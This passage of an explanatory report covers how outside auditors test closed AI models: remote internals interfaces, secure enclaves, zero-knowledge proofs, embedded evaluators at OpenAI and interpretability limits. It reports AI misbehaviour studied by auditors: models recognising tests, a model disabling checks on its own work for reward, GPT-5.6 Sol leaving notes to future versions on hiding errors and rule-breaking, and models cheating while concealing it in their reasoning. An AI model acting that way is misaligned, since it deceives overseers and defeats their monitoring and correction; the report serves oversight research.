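To run a graph, the server needs the prompts, the probe and the steering vector in readable form. A developer that owns the server can therefore see what the auditor is testing, and it learns more from the graph than it would from a list of questions. In the Llama example, the developer would learn that the auditor suspects the model of recognising tests, which prompts count as tests, and which layer the auditor considers informative. It could use this to fix the problem, or to train the model until that probe stops detecting it.

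A contract can forbid the developer to train the model on the auditor's prompts, though an outsider would have trouble proving a breach. The auditor could also save some prompts for the end of the audit, when the developer has no time left to retrain the model. Those prompts work for only one audit, because the developer will have seen them.

A more lasting solution would be for a third party to run the server. Shevlane imagined a central organisation, a "GitHub for structured access", that would host many developers' models and decide who could do what with them. He proposed it because small developers can't afford to build an interface, but a neutral host would also keep auditors' questions private from developers. Leading developers would object that this creates another copy of their weights that could be stolen, and a host holding several companies' models would be an attractive target.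 Hardware that hides the computation from the machine's owner might protect both the weights and the auditors' questions, if it can run models of this size.

Other proposals let an independent body decide what access to allow while the developer keeps the weights. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) asks policymakers to create an independently mediated programme for researchers. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggests that a neutral third party decide which uses a developer should permit. Bucknall and Trager propose a board, separate from the company's own research, to weigh each application. Such a body could stop a developer from turning away critics, but the developer would still see their prompts.

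An auditor without a copy of the weights also can't repeat an experiment to check that the server ran it as requested, and can only look for inconsistencies in the results. For example, if the auditor replaces the final layer's activations for one prompt with those from another, the model should give exactly the second prompt's probabilities for the next token. A developer that returned made-up activations would fail this check, but one that ran the whole experiment on a different model would pass.

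### Checking results before they leave

On NDIF, users choose which results they get back by marking them with .save(). A developer would want its own filter between the server and the auditor, run by people or by software.

Under Shevlane's first suggestion, the developer's staff could read each result before returning it. This is secure but slow. If a review takes a day, an auditor with 20 business days gets at most 20 rounds, and each mistake in the code uses up a round. The auditor could save rounds by testing the code elsewhere first. Bucknall and Trager cite a proposal from the non-profit OpenMined in which auditors write their code against a mock version of the system, and the developer then runs it on the real one. An open model on NDIF could serve as the mock, although a probe that works on Llama may need a different layer, or different examples, on another model.

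Automatic filters are much faster than human review. They could release text, error rates over large groups and a fixed allowance of raw numbers on their own, and send only unusual requests to a person. An auditor could then test a probe on one layer, see that it performs badly and try the next layer within a minute. The developer bears more risk, because a filter enforces only the rules someone thought of, and a patient user can spread an extraction over many permitted requests.

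### Whether developers have offered it

In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wrote that their system could not reach models such as GPT-4 and Claude. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that developers still often restricted external evaluators to black-box access, and they discussed interfaces with white-box tools as a safeguard that companies could adopt. The access METR reported receiving for GPT-5.6 Sol that summer did not include activations, gradients or fine-tuning. None of these accounts describes a leading developer letting outsiders run their own experiments on a closed model's internals through an interface like NDIF's. Such an arrangement could exist privately, and the METR researchers who received nearly the same access as Anthropic's staff may have used the company's internal tools.

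By 2021 Anthropic had Garçon, a remote interface to its models' internals, which suggests that engineering is not the main obstacle, at least for Anthropic. Garçon let its users run arbitrary code, so a company opening a similar tool to outsiders would have to add the restrictions on code, the output filter and a reserved copy of the model. Bucknall and Trager expected the cost of building and running a research interface to deter companies unless they also benefited from the outside research. Every new interface also gives attackers another way in.

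## Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs

A developer that runs an auditor's experiments on its own server keeps the weights secret but sees every test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes this as one half of a mutual privacy problem, which exists when the model's owner and the evaluator each require some information that the other keeps private.

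Evaluators want information that developers hide, including activations and training details. Developers rarely need to read an evaluator's test questions, but they do want to know that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits. The easiest way to find out is to watch the evaluation, which exposes the questions.

Evaluators keep their questions secret because a model trained on them can score well without having the ability being tested. The makers of ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and held back the fully private set, since anything sent through a company's interface might leak. Some developers offer not to store prompts, but evaluators can't easily verify this. Bucknall and colleagues also point to Volkswagen, whose software recognised the US emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and weakened the emission controls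 the rest of the time. AI developers usually know when an audit is under way, so they wouldn't need to detect it.

Hiding the tests from the developer can make an audit less effective. After METR (then called ARC) audited one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that deeper access and better information could give evaluators much of that benefit, though they might spend time rediscovering what the developer already knew.

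### How an enclave works

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected computing area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read and whose software outsiders can verify. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe how the owner of an ordinary rented computer could cheat by reading the customer's data, or by running a different program and sending back false results.

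When a secure enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. Someone who opened the machine and read that memory would find only scrambled data, and the key disappears when the enclave stops.

Attestation lets an outsider check which software a system has loaded. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key. As the software loads, the system computes a hash of each layer, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in that layer changes. The chip signs the list of hashes. The outsider can then check the signature against the certificate and the hashes against the expected values.

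A matching hash is useful only if the outsider knows what the software does. The source code therefore has to be open to inspection and build into exactly the same file every time, so that anyone can rebuild it and compare hashes. The software also has to be secure, because an enclave that let an administrator log in remotely could pass the check, and the administrator could then change the program.

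The chip's lowest software layers are closed, so users have to trust the manufacturer. Trask and colleagues write that the cloud company and the manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantee, though it would also fail if the chip's secrets leaked.

### An audit that releases one number

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol in which weights and tests go into an enclave and one result comes out. Suppose an auditor has 500 secret prompts and wants to know how often a model gives a toxic reply. With the checks that Trask and colleagues recommend, the audit would go like this:

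1. The developer and the auditor agree on the enclave's software. Each rebuilds it from source, or has someone they trust do so, and notes the expected hashes.
2. The machine starts the enclave, which creates a fresh pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the enclave can decrypt it.
3. The chip signs a report containing the hashes and the public key. Each party supplies a random number that the report must include, which prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new.
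4. If everything matches, the developer encrypts the weights and sends them in. The auditor does the same with the prompts and the scoring code.
5. The enclave runs the prompts through the model. The scoring code counts 12 toxic replies and outputs 2.4 per cent.
6. The chip signs a statement that ties this figure to the hashes of the weights, the prompts and the scoring code. The statement goes into a public log, and the enclave shuts down.

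A single number leaks very little about a model's weights, even if the scoring code is malicious. A percentage with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry only about ten bits of information.

Each side may also want to hide its code. Trask and colleagues let both parties black out sensitive parts, while software confirms that the hidden parts use only operations on an agreed list, such as adding two arrays of numbers. None of these operations can send data out of the enclave, so neither side needs to read the other's hidden code to know that it can't leak secrets.

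Schnabl and colleagues tested their protocol on Llama 3.1 8B in Amazon enclaves, which have no graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that usually run large models). The model produced 1.84 tokens a second in the enclave and 202 on an ordinary GPU. At the prices they list, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, about 48 times as much. Their headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with ordinary processors outside an enclave.

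The weights also had to be compressed to 4 bits each. The protocol can prove that a compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. The two models gave toxic replies at similar rates (2.4 and 2.6 per cent), but on a general knowledge test the compressed model scored 51.4 per cent and the full one 58.9 per cent. The scores differed partly because the two set-ups handled different lengths of text.

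### Two pilots

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 rehearsal by OpenMined, Anthropic and what was then called the UK AI Safety Institute. The rehearsal used an enclave with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The small open model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset for the institute's secret tests. Writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, including 1 minute and 11 seconds of computing time. The outside researcher could see GPT-2's full architecture, which a commercial developer would not normally allow. OpenMined concedes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the rehearsal missed the main goal because neither side put real secrets in the enclave.

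In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test that used real secrets. AVERI evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts that the industry group MLCommons had never shown to any model, covering weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own secret prompts on the same model. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers, so full replies left the enclave rather than just a single score. That should add little risk for Google, since any customer can collect the model's replies.

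*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. Trask and colleagues list limits that weaken this claim. Removing all proprietary code from Gemini's software would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI could not have all of the software inspected or checked against the list of safe operations. Outsiders can't exactly rebuild the enclave's operating system, because the build requires private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, and Google also owned the model and the cloud it ran on. AVERI knowingly accepted the uninspected code. Its prompts were probably much safer than on an ordinary interface, where they would have arrived in plain text, but their secrecy still depended partly on trusting Google.

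A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at two bytes per weight, enough to fill 25 H100 GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that GPU enclaves could not span several GPUs. Newer NVIDIA chips also encrypt the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Trask and colleagues cite NVIDIA's figure that GPU enclaves slow computation by less than 5 per cent, and consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck. Charnock and colleagues write that all parties still have to be online at the same time.

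### Matching the audited model to the one on sale

An enclave audit shows how one particular file of weights performed, but the developer could still sell a different model. Schnabl and colleagues address this by running the product in an enclave too. The enclave fetches the audit's signed statement from the public log, computes the hash of the weights the developer loads, and stops if it doesn't match the hash in the statement. A customer then sends an encrypted prompt and gets back an answer with a signature that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

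The developer would have to serve all its customers from enclaves. The signed hashes would also have to cover its filters and hidden instructions, because the developer could otherwise change the product's behaviour without altering the weights. Every update to the weights would produce a new hash, and the old score would no longer apply.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest that developers start with a simpler step, giving each model version a label that reveals nothing about it. This would help honest developers avoid mix-ups, but customers would have to trust that the label was accurate. Brundage and colleagues mention methods that may detect large changes to the weights through ordinary queries, though researchers don't yet know the limits of these methods.

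### When the hardware fails

Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in enclave hardware. Some attacks infer secrets from timing or from patterns in the encrypted memory. Others interrupt the processor at chosen moments, induce faults, or give it false information about where data is stored. In large clusters, the timing of messages between processors could also reveal how a model is built.

Manufacturers can fix some flaws with updates, and the attestation report includes the version of the chip's software, so users can refuse outdated machines. But an update can't retrieve weights that have already leaked. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware, so that readers can choose which signature to trust. This makes the result harder to fake but increases the risk of a leak, because breaking any one of the enclaves would expose the secrets.

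A leak would also do more harm to the developer than to the auditor. The auditor could write new prompts at some expense, but the developer could lose a model that cost tens of millions of dollars or more to train. It therefore makes sense to put the enclave in the developer's own data centre or cloud, where an attacker would also have to get past the developer's ordinary security. The developer would then be the party best placed to attack the enclave, but it could gain only the auditor's prompts.

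### Proofs that need no special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), such a proof has to meet three conditions: an honest prover can always convince the checker, a prover without the hidden information cannot, and the checker learns only that the statement is true.

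In an audit, the developer first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them. For the two-input network from the first section, the developer could commit to the five weights and then prove that they give an output of 2 at (1, 1). The proof software turns each multiplication and addition into an equation and shows that all the equations hold. The auditor learns the output but not the weights, and the developer can't use a different network for the next input. But the proof covers only the inputs tested, so it would still be valid if the auditor never tried the corner where the flaw is.

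*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a model with secret weights reached a stated accuracy or fairness score on public inputs. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) also covers training. The developer commits to the training data and the weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. A rightsholder could then ask for proof of whether a copyrighted work was in the data, and the developer couldn't answer from a doctored copy of the data. The method keeps the weights and data secret but not the architecture, and the paper demonstrates it on simple recommender systems and image classifiers.

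Bucknall and colleagues object that both designs let the developer see the entire audit. The developer needs the inputs to compute the proof, so these methods protect the developer's secrets but not the auditor's.

Generating the proofs is also slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an existing system, zkLLM, on Llama 2 7B. One proof took 388.3 seconds to generate and 2.36 seconds to check. At that speed, a single machine would need four and a half days to generate proofs for 1,000 prompts. The paper's own method generates and checks a proof in milliseconds, but it replaces the cryptographic guarantee with weaker assumptions, and its proofs reveal some of the model's weights and activations.

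*NanoZK* (2026) proves a model's layers one at a time. On one ordinary processor, it took about 6.3 seconds to prove one of the two main parts of a layer in models up to the size of GPT-2 Small (124 million weights). The other part, attention, took longer as the models got wider. A proof of training has to cover many separate training steps, and according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), going beyond toy examples requires better ways of combining the proofs for those steps. As of April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still described the proofs as too computationally demanding for language models with tens of billions of weights.

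| Method | Hides the weights from the auditor | Hides the tests from the developer | What the auditor has to trust | Extra computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's own interface | Yes, if outputs are limited | No | The developer | Almost none |
| Secure enclave | Yes | Yes | The chip maker, and any code nobody could inspect | Under 5% on GPUs, by NVIDIA's figure |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | Not in the 2024 designs | The mathematics | Minutes per answer for a 7-billion-weight model |

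*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits where people want evidence they can recheck without trusting hardware, and enclaves where they are willing to trust the hardware. Of the two, only enclaves currently look practical for leading language models.

### Studying a model's internals inside an enclave

Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs work best when the parties know in advance what they want to compute, which an auditor studying a model's internals usually doesn't. If a probe fails at one layer, the auditor tries another. If steering has a strange effect, the auditor designs a new experiment to explain it, and can't ask for approval of that experiment before seeing the effect.

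If both parties had to approve every experiment and each approval took 28 minutes, as in the 2024 rehearsal, an auditor could run about 340 experiments in 20 eight-hour days, provided staff on both sides did nothing else. NDIF, the remote service described in the last section, ran a simple experiment on a small model in one second.

The parties could instead approve a set of rules once. The auditor would write experiments with a tool such as NNsight, which the 2024 team suggested adding to its system, and encrypt them so that the developer could not see them. Inside the enclave, software that both sides had inspected would check each experiment against the rules, run the permitted ones and return the results without revealing the weights to the auditor.

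As with any remote interface, the rules would have to block combinations of operations that copy the model's weights. Because an enclave hides the auditor's experiments from the developer, the developer can't watch for suspicious patterns that the rules miss, as it could on its own server.

A mixed approach would avoid much of this difficulty. Before the audit, the developer would publish a hash of the weights. The auditor would first explore the model through the developer's own interface, using prompts it was willing to reveal. It would then run a final test in an enclave with secret prompts and release only the score. The developer would learn what the auditor suspected, but it could not retrain the model before the final test without changing the hash. The developer could still use what it learned to train its next model against the same probe.

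Zero-knowledge proofs could make the exploration itself more trustworthy. If a developer returned activations with a proof that they came from the committed weights, it could not invent them or run the experiment on another model. Each proof takes more than six minutes for a model of 7 billion weights, so an auditor would probably ask for proofs only of the few results that the conclusions depend on.

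## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Embedded evaluation is an alternative to remote interfaces and enclaves. An outside assessor works for a period on the developer's premises or inside its systems, usually on computers the developer supplies. The weights stay where they are, and the developer doesn't need a new interface, because its own staff already have tools for experimenting on the model. The assessor can also read the training code and question the people who wrote it.

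Having auditors work on site addresses the fear that weights will leak from an auditor's computer. The company still controls how much auditors see, because they can open only the files it has made available to their accounts. It can also see whatever they run on its machines, so their secret tests are no safer than they would be on a remote interface.

### The case for working on site

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) bases its argument on the attack on Hugging Face in July. Until recently, outside testers often received a finished model shortly before release. The attack happened much earlier in development, so no test of the finished model could have caught it. Apollo adds that a misaligned model might do serious harm inside the company long before release, for instance by trying to poison its successor.

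The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place where it runs agents and how it responds to a warning. Apollo cites METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 on this point. An auditor can't learn about these procedures from a model's weights.

Apollo's other reason is evaluation awareness, which makes a model hard to test because it can recognise tests. An evaluator inside the company can read records, unavailable to outsiders, of what the company's AI agents did while working for its own staff. This avoids having to invent a scenario the model will believe. The records have gaps, since an agent may suspect a test during ordinary work, and something it would do once in a million tasks may not have happened yet. They are still better evidence about ordinary behaviour than any staged test.

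### Two reviews at OpenAI in the summer

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research tested embedded work at OpenAI by reviewing the system that monitors its agents. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, each organisation sent one researcher, and the two could consult internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and issued them devices that stayed on the premises. The review covered the system as it stood on 21 July, although OpenAI was expanding it during that period.

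This was mostly outside-the-box access, which suited the task. Someone looking for holes in monitoring software needs the code that decides which actions to record, and has less use for a model's activations.

The Hugging Face investigation had different terms. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days on site, or 18 person-days in total, examining OpenAI's internal records of the attack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

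More access alone would not have solved that problem. If OpenAI had supplied ten times as many transcripts for the same six days, the researchers would have had to delegate even more of the reading. Even with more time, records show only what the agents did and wrote. To test an explanation of why, an evaluator would want to put a model back in the same situation with one detail changed, which requires access to the model.

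### What "employee-level" access would mean

In September, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". On 22 September, OpenAI published the four areas and seven principles it wanted outside assessors to follow, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Anthropic's arrangement with six METR researchers, who had nearly the same access as its own staff, is the nearest match to either pledge so far.

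"Employee-level access" is an imprecise term, because a company that divides its secrets into compartments, as RAND recommends, gives different employees different access. A researcher may run experiments on a model's weights every day, for example, while a salesperson may never see them.

METR's October proposal is more precise. Mother Jones quotes its wording, which says independent experiments should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". That includes the training code and the company's simulation tools. The proposal covers three subjects:

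- alignment, meaning how to analyse a developer's internal incidents, and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment
- control, meaning whether the developer's internal agents could get away with serious harm without anyone catching them
- AI research and development, meaning how much automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company

The alignment part shows why METR would want the training code. Suppose a developer penalises its model during training whenever the model's written reasoning mentions cheating, and the mentions disappear. The model may have stopped cheating, or it may still cheat without writing about it. To find out, an evaluator could continue training one checkpoint both with and without the penalty, then count how often each version cheats on tasks where cheating can be detected without reading the reasoning. An evaluator who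 could only query the finished model couldn't make this comparison.

Training code computes activations and gradients at every step. An evaluator who can run and change that code therefore has what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, even if no agreement uses the term.

### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators. What they did and whether it justified dismissal are disputed.

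OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired mishandled sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond that. In a 9 October statement carried by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said the investigation had found a breach of trust that the researchers' public letter left out. They denied that raising safety concerns had played any part in the firings, and said OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

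The researchers call the stated reasons a pretext. In posts reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said nobody specified what he had said or when, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

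OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The researchers worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. METR was still among the assessors OpenAI named in November, though for a narrower job than it had proposed.

The case matters for embedded evaluation even if OpenAI was right. Korbak's job was to talk to evaluators, and he says he still doesn't know which conversation went beyond what was allowed. Other employees would need written limits before they could speak freely to embedded evaluators.

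### The agreements of 16 November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal values produce its behaviour, and Transluce is a non-profit research lab. The terms of the agreements differ considerably. In the table, "Not specified" means the announced terms do not settle the point.

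| | Apollo | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Duration | Four months, with six staff | Not specified | Not specified | Six weeks from early December |
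| Models and checkpoints | Selected public and unreleased models, and queries to checkpoints | Internal models, not named | Samples from relevant checkpoints of that run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only |
| Activations or weights | Not specified | "Model internals" | Not specified | Not specified |
| Contact with staff | Employees OpenAI approves; Apollo can suggest names | Not specified | Not specified | Researchers OpenAI approves |
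| What OpenAI can redact | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Two reports | Findings as the work progresses | Findings, after redaction | One report, on released models only |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever scored well. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run and repeat its experiments as it learns more. OpenAI has agreed in principle to a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but the two have not settled its scope.

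The four firms are not all auditors in the same sense. An audit assures other people that a claim is accurate, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

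### Who can look inside a model

Goodfire is the only assessor whose announced terms mention a model's internals. Its staff will run its interpretability software on OpenAI's models, which must involve reading at least some activations. The terms do not specify whether the staff can also read the weights, compute gradients or change activations.

OpenAI says assessors may receive "model checkpoints", which sounds like access to weights because a checkpoint is a file of them, but the descriptions of what each organization can do are more limited. METR can sample from checkpoints, meaning it can have them produce text. Apollo can send queries to them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Transluce will see raw chains of thought and may use some of its own tools on the models, though Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*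 does not say whether those tools may read activations. OpenAI also promises Apollo and Transluce "the tools and compute needed" for independent testing, which it could interpret broadly or narrowly. Taken literally, these descriptions give the three organizations black-box access to more versions of the model than usual, plus considerable outside-the-box access.

In May, Apollo and AVERI asked that the minimum access for outside evaluators include activations and fine-tuning. OpenAI's description of Apollo's access mentions neither, though Apollo will get code, datasets and records of training runs, with the reasoning and rewards where available.

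For some of Apollo's questions, the records are more useful than activations would be. For example, Apollo will assess the claim that training did not reward subversion, meaning a model undermining the controls on itself or its successors. Suppose that in 50 of 10,000 training attempts the model disabled a check on its own work, and that those attempts scored 0.9 on average while comparable honest ones scored 0.6. Training would then have been teaching the model to disable checks, and the evaluator could see this from the reward records alone. OpenAI had already found something similar while training GPT-5.6 Sol, which began leaving notes for its future versions about hiding errors and rule-breaking from users.

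Another claim is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any subversion. Activations would matter more for testing this claim, because a model may plan something without writing it down. Apollo could still disprove the claim with text alone, by finding a model that subverts a safeguard while its written reasoning looks innocent. If Apollo found no such case, the model might still have unwritten plans it never acted on.

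After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said that a model that seems to misbehave less may only be hiding it better. Access to checkpoints helps METR detect this. If an early checkpoint cheats and admits it in its reasoning, and a later one cheats as often without mentioning it, METR would have evidence of hiding that it could not get from the finished model alone.

### Talking to staff and publishing what they say

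Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has the most detailed rules on conversations. OpenAI chooses whom Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wants to report a problem without management knowing therefore can't do so through Apollo.

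Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish it if it found one. If the records didn't settle the question and OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of what Apollo publishes, but it also gives OpenAI an advantage whenever an employee's word is the only evidence.

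Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publicly explain its conditions and limits as essential. Transluce has similar rights and will report what access it requested, which requests OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. In the summer review of the monitoring system, METR and Redwood could not even disclose redactions, so the November terms are clearly better on this point.

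Transluce has published the terms of its work with OpenAI in unusual detail. It takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs, equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can take disputes over access or redaction to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full report.

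The weakest term is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. Apollo's main argument for embedded work was that the worst risks may arise inside the company before release. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in an unreleased model, the board committee will learn of it without the public being told.

### What critics said, and OpenAI's reply

Many safety researchers said the agreements fell far short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors have the same access as employees, and that hiring them for one set task is not enough. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but noted that none of the four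 assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Mother Jones objected that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. The magazine is not a neutral critic, since its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but the published terms support most of its objection. OpenAI can refuse Apollo information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and intellectual property could cover almost anything about how the company trains a model. Giving assessors different terms is easier to defend. An assessor studying a training run needs different files from one studying a set of tests, and uniform terms might give everyone only the least that any of them needs.

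OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That may well be true, but the complaint is that Altman promised more. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's scope is "less expansive" than METR proposed. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord without mentioning the September pledge.

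The new terms have produced no findings yet, since Transluce starts in December and Apollo has given no start date. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and information on how test results affect release decisions. By then, Transluce's list of declined requests should give outsiders some idea of whether OpenAI is giving deeper access, as it says it will.

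## Whether internal access is worth its cost while the tools are immature

Of OpenAI's four November agreements with outside assessors, only Goodfire's mentions a model's internals. A sceptic of white-box access could call this about right, for the following reasons:

1. The main benefit of white-box access is interpretability.
2. Interpretability cannot yet support the firm conclusions an audit needs.
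3. The costs of access are certain.
4. Auditors should therefore ask for more queries, time and documents instead.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) made an early version of this case, arguing that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it, especially if they want to catch a deceptive model. The best-supported claim in the case is that the tools are immature.

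### The sparse autoencoder results

By early 2025, much of the interpretability field had put effort into sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of patterns and rebuilds each set of activations from a few of those patterns. Researchers try to name each pattern by looking at the texts that activate it.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether these patterns helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts even when a jailbreak disguised it. They expected a classifier that relied on a few nameable patterns to ignore quirks of its training examples and so cope better with new jailbreaks. They trained classifiers on activations from Gemma 2 9B, an open model, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, some with unfamiliar jailbreaks.

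The result was the opposite of what they expected. An ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the raw activations, scored an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Classifiers limited to one sparse autoencoder pattern couldn't fit the training examples. Those using about 20 patterns fit them but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe also scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations than on the originals, so the autoencoder had discarded useful information.

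The autoencoder did help to debug the data. One of the patterns that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was responding to question marks, which worked because only the harmless examples contained questions. Smith and colleagues cleaned the data, which probably helped the linear probe too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simpler methods could spot such quirks about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results for sparse autoencoders kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a strong alternative method. The DeepMind team gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, though it kept them as one tool among others.

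Research in 2026 has not resolved the problems with sparse autoencoders. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, even though they reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Accurate reconstruction is therefore not enough for an auditor to assume that a tool has found the features that matter.

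These results help the sceptic less than they seem to, because the winning linear probe also needs activations. Marks, whose team ran the hidden-objective experiment, argued in a reply that a probe used only as a classifier shouldn't count as interpretability, since nobody has to understand the direction it finds. On that view, the DeepMind test counts against interpretability but not against access to activations. It isn't strong evidence for access either, because Smith and colleagues had thousands of labelled examples, which nobody has for a commercial model's lies, and because harmful intent is often plain from the prompt.

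### Nanda's argument about deception

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, made a broader case in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) against an argument he had once accepted. The argument was that reliably detecting deception requires looking inside a model, because a deceptive model can write whatever people want to read, but faking its internal computation seems much harder. Amodei had written hopefully that looking inside models might make it possible, among other things, to block all jailbreaks systematically.

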